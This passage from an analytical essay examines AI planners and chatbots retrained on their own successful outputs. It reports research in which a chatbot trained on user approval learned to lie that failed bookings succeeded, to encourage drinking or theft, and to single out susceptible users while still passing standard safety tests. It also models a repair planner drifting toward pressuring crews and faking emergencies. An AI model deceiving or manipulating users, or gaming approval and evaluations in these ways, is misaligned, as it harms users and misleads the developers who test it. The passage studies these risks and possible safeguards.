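Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a similar result for image generators. Users often choose one picture from several, and the chosen pictures end up in later training data. When users choose from a very large number of pictures, *t* rounds of retraining have the same effect as maximising the users' reward directly, with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for departing from the original model. The retraining doesn't need an explicit reward, because the users' choices already reflect it.

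Ferbach and colleagues also prove that a model retrained only on its own selected output loses diversity. The utility's log can therefore lose the coverage that renewal was meant to provide. After twenty rounds, a log of 1,000 jobs would contain, on average, less than one plain plan. If crews then stopped responding to pressure, the log would hold almost no recent evidence of how well a plain plan works.

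Repeatedly requesting a return and retraining on the results maximises the chance of getting that return, which may not maximise the average return. In the gambling game of Paster and colleagues, the safe action always pays 1 and a gamble pays 1 only half the time. Each round of requesting 1 doubles the odds of choosing the safe action over the gamble, so the average return rises from −0.17 after one round to 0.30 after two and 0.89 after five. Retraining gradually removes the effect of luck here, but it changes nothing in the example of Yang and colleagues. Only the action with a 1 per cent chance of success ever returns 100, so a model that is always asked for 100 keeps choosing it despite its low average.

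The effect is harder to predict for plans with several steps. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) treats the original Decision Transformer as one round of a procedure that the online version repeats. It proves that the repeated procedure converges to optimal policies in deterministic environments and comes close in nearly deterministic ones. Where chance plays a larger part, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can abruptly change how well the model reaches its goals. The proofs assume a finite number of states and unlimited data, so they give little indication of how fast a real planner would change.

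### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) ran a loop of this kind with language models and simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model talked with another language model that played the user and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and used the new version for the next round. The conversations came from about 128,000 opening situations of four types: therapy-like talks, bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

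The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds, and its behavior became more extreme. In the booking conversations, the booking software always failed, and users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drinking, gambling or theft.

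The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and to give them that encouragement, while it treated nearly everyone else properly. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only visible difference was whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to tell them apart by colour preference. When the opening messages gave no clue, it learned to identify susceptible users during the conversation, though less accurately. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

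Selective influence of this kind would be hard to see in a utility's monthly figures. Suppose pressure helps with only 2 per cent of crews, the log identifies the crew, and dispatchers initially pressured each crew in 10 per cent of its jobs. After five rounds, the planner pressures the susceptible crews in 54 per cent of their jobs and the others still in 10 per cent, so the overall rate has risen only from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Standard tests may also miss the change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language.

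Williams and colleagues mainly trained their models on both good and bad examples. In earlier trials, they trained them only to imitate the best-rated conversations from each round, which is closer to repeated conditioning. The results were similar, but training was slower and less reliable. The experiment therefore supports the direction of change calculated for the utility's log, though not the speed.

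It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen with real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad conduct and acknowledge some of the situations were unrealistic. In the advice conversations, for instance, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was also too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

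### Keeping part of the log human

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks suggests that a fixed share of the training data, such as half, should always come from the original human record. Let *h* be that share, and let $p_n$ be the share of the planner's plans that pressure crews after *n* rounds. The next log then contains pressuring plans in the proportion $x_n$, and conditioning on success raises this to $p_{n+1}$:

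$$x_n = 0.1\,h + (1-h)\,p_n, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{1.6\,x_n}{1 + 0.6\,x_n}$$

With *h* at one half, the share of pressuring plans rises from 15 per cent to 19, 21, 23 and 24 per cent over the first five rounds, then levels off at 26 per cent. Other values of *h* give very different results in the long run.

| Share of the log that stays human | Plans that eventually pressure the crew |
|---|---|
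| None | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 75% | 18% |
| All | 15% |

A small share of the planner's own data may be enough to correct many of its errors. In the tandem experiment of Ostrovski and colleagues, the passive network's disadvantage shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of its data came from its own play. If 20 per cent of the utility planner's data came from its own plans, it would eventually pressure crews in 17 per cent of them, only two percentage points more than with no renewal. Video games are very different from pump repairs, but the comparison suggests that a utility need not choose between a frozen planner and one that learns mainly from its own results.

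The fixed share also limits tactics that no dispatcher ever used. While a new tactic is rare, each round multiplies its frequency by (1 − *h*) times the ratio of its success rate to that of ordinary plans. If *h* is one half and the ratio is 1.6, the factor is 0.8 and the tactic dies out. If *h* is one half and the new tactic succeeds 80 per cent of the time while ordinary plans succeed 20 per cent of the time, the factor is 2 and the tactic spreads until it appears in two-thirds of plans. The same limit applies to good ideas, so if the planner discovers a cheap bearing test that raises success from 50 to 80 per cent, the test also dies out.

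The fixed share of human data doesn't help in the same way when the planner maximises estimated value. It still preserves evidence about plain plans, but such a planner chooses whichever plan has the higher estimate, however rare that plan is.

Williams and colleagues tested a related safeguard by mixing general safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the training data, harmful conduct fell only a little. The models did score better on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. This isn't quite a test of Marks's proposal, because the added examples came from other datasets and didn't show people handling the same conversations well. A record of dispatchers planning the same kinds of repair might restrain a planner more.

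Marks also expects new conduct to spread slowly enough for people to notice and discourage it. The arithmetic partly supports this. If one plan in 1,000 pressures the crew at first, the share takes ten rounds to reach 10 per cent, but only five more to pass one half. With quarterly retraining, people would have two and a half years to notice the pressure while it is still uncommon, provided that someone is looking for it.

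The requested return also matters. Marks compares keeping it fixed with raising it as results improve, for example to the 95th percentile of past returns, and he favours raising it. In the repair example, an honest plan returned 15 and a false emergency returned 16, so a planner always asked for 15 would write only honest plans. If a tenth of the logged plans were false emergencies, the 95th percentile would be 16, and a planner asked for that return would write only false emergencies.

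### Leaving out the planner's own episodes

The utility could instead renew the log only with jobs that dispatchers planned. The log would then cover new pumps, and the planner would still get no direct execution feedback. But the log would never show how crews respond to the planner, and it would gain fewer new rows as dispatchers planned fewer jobs. The separation is also hard to maintain. If dispatchers copy phrases from the planner's drafts because those phrases seem to work, the planner still influences the log through jobs recorded as the dispatchers' own. Ferbach and colleagues note that a large collection of web images used to train image generators already contains generated pictures.

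Other planners could supply more varied plans, including actions that no dispatcher has tried. But the planner would still lack results for the plans it would choose itself, like the passive learner in the tandem experiment. Training on other planners' results may not prevent the loop either. Suppose two utilities start with the same log and exchange results, so that each planner trains only on the other's jobs. If both condition on success, the share of pressuring plans rises from 15 to 22 to 31 per cent, just as it would if each had trained on its own jobs. To break the loop, the new data has to come from a source that didn't learn from the planner's results and doesn't select for pressure.

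### Waiting for a review

A utility could also have reviewers remove the pressuring plans they find in each new log before using it for training. If they catch a share *c* of these plans and remove no plain ones, each round multiplies the odds of pressure by 1.6(1 − *c*). The odds fall if *c* is above 37.5 per cent, so even mediocre reviewers could keep pressure from spreading if they missed plans at random.

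Having reviewers remove manipulative plans before each round of training probably wouldn't stop manipulation from spreading. Suppose 5 per cent of plans contain open threats and another 5 per cent contain subtle hints, and both kinds succeed 80 per cent of the time. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the threats but only 10 per cent of the hints, then after five rounds threats have almost disappeared, but 26 per cent of plans contain hints. Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift when they used a language model to remove harmful conversations before each round. Their booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all. Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in several of their settings, but no version worked best in all of them.

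If the reviewers catch nothing, renewing less often only slows the process. Ten rounds take two and a half years with quarterly renewal and ten years with annual renewal, and the share of pressuring plans reaches 92 per cent either way. Renewing less often also slows corrections by the same amount. With annual renewal, evidence in favour of grease could be available for most of a year while the planner went on ordering replacements that crews distrust.
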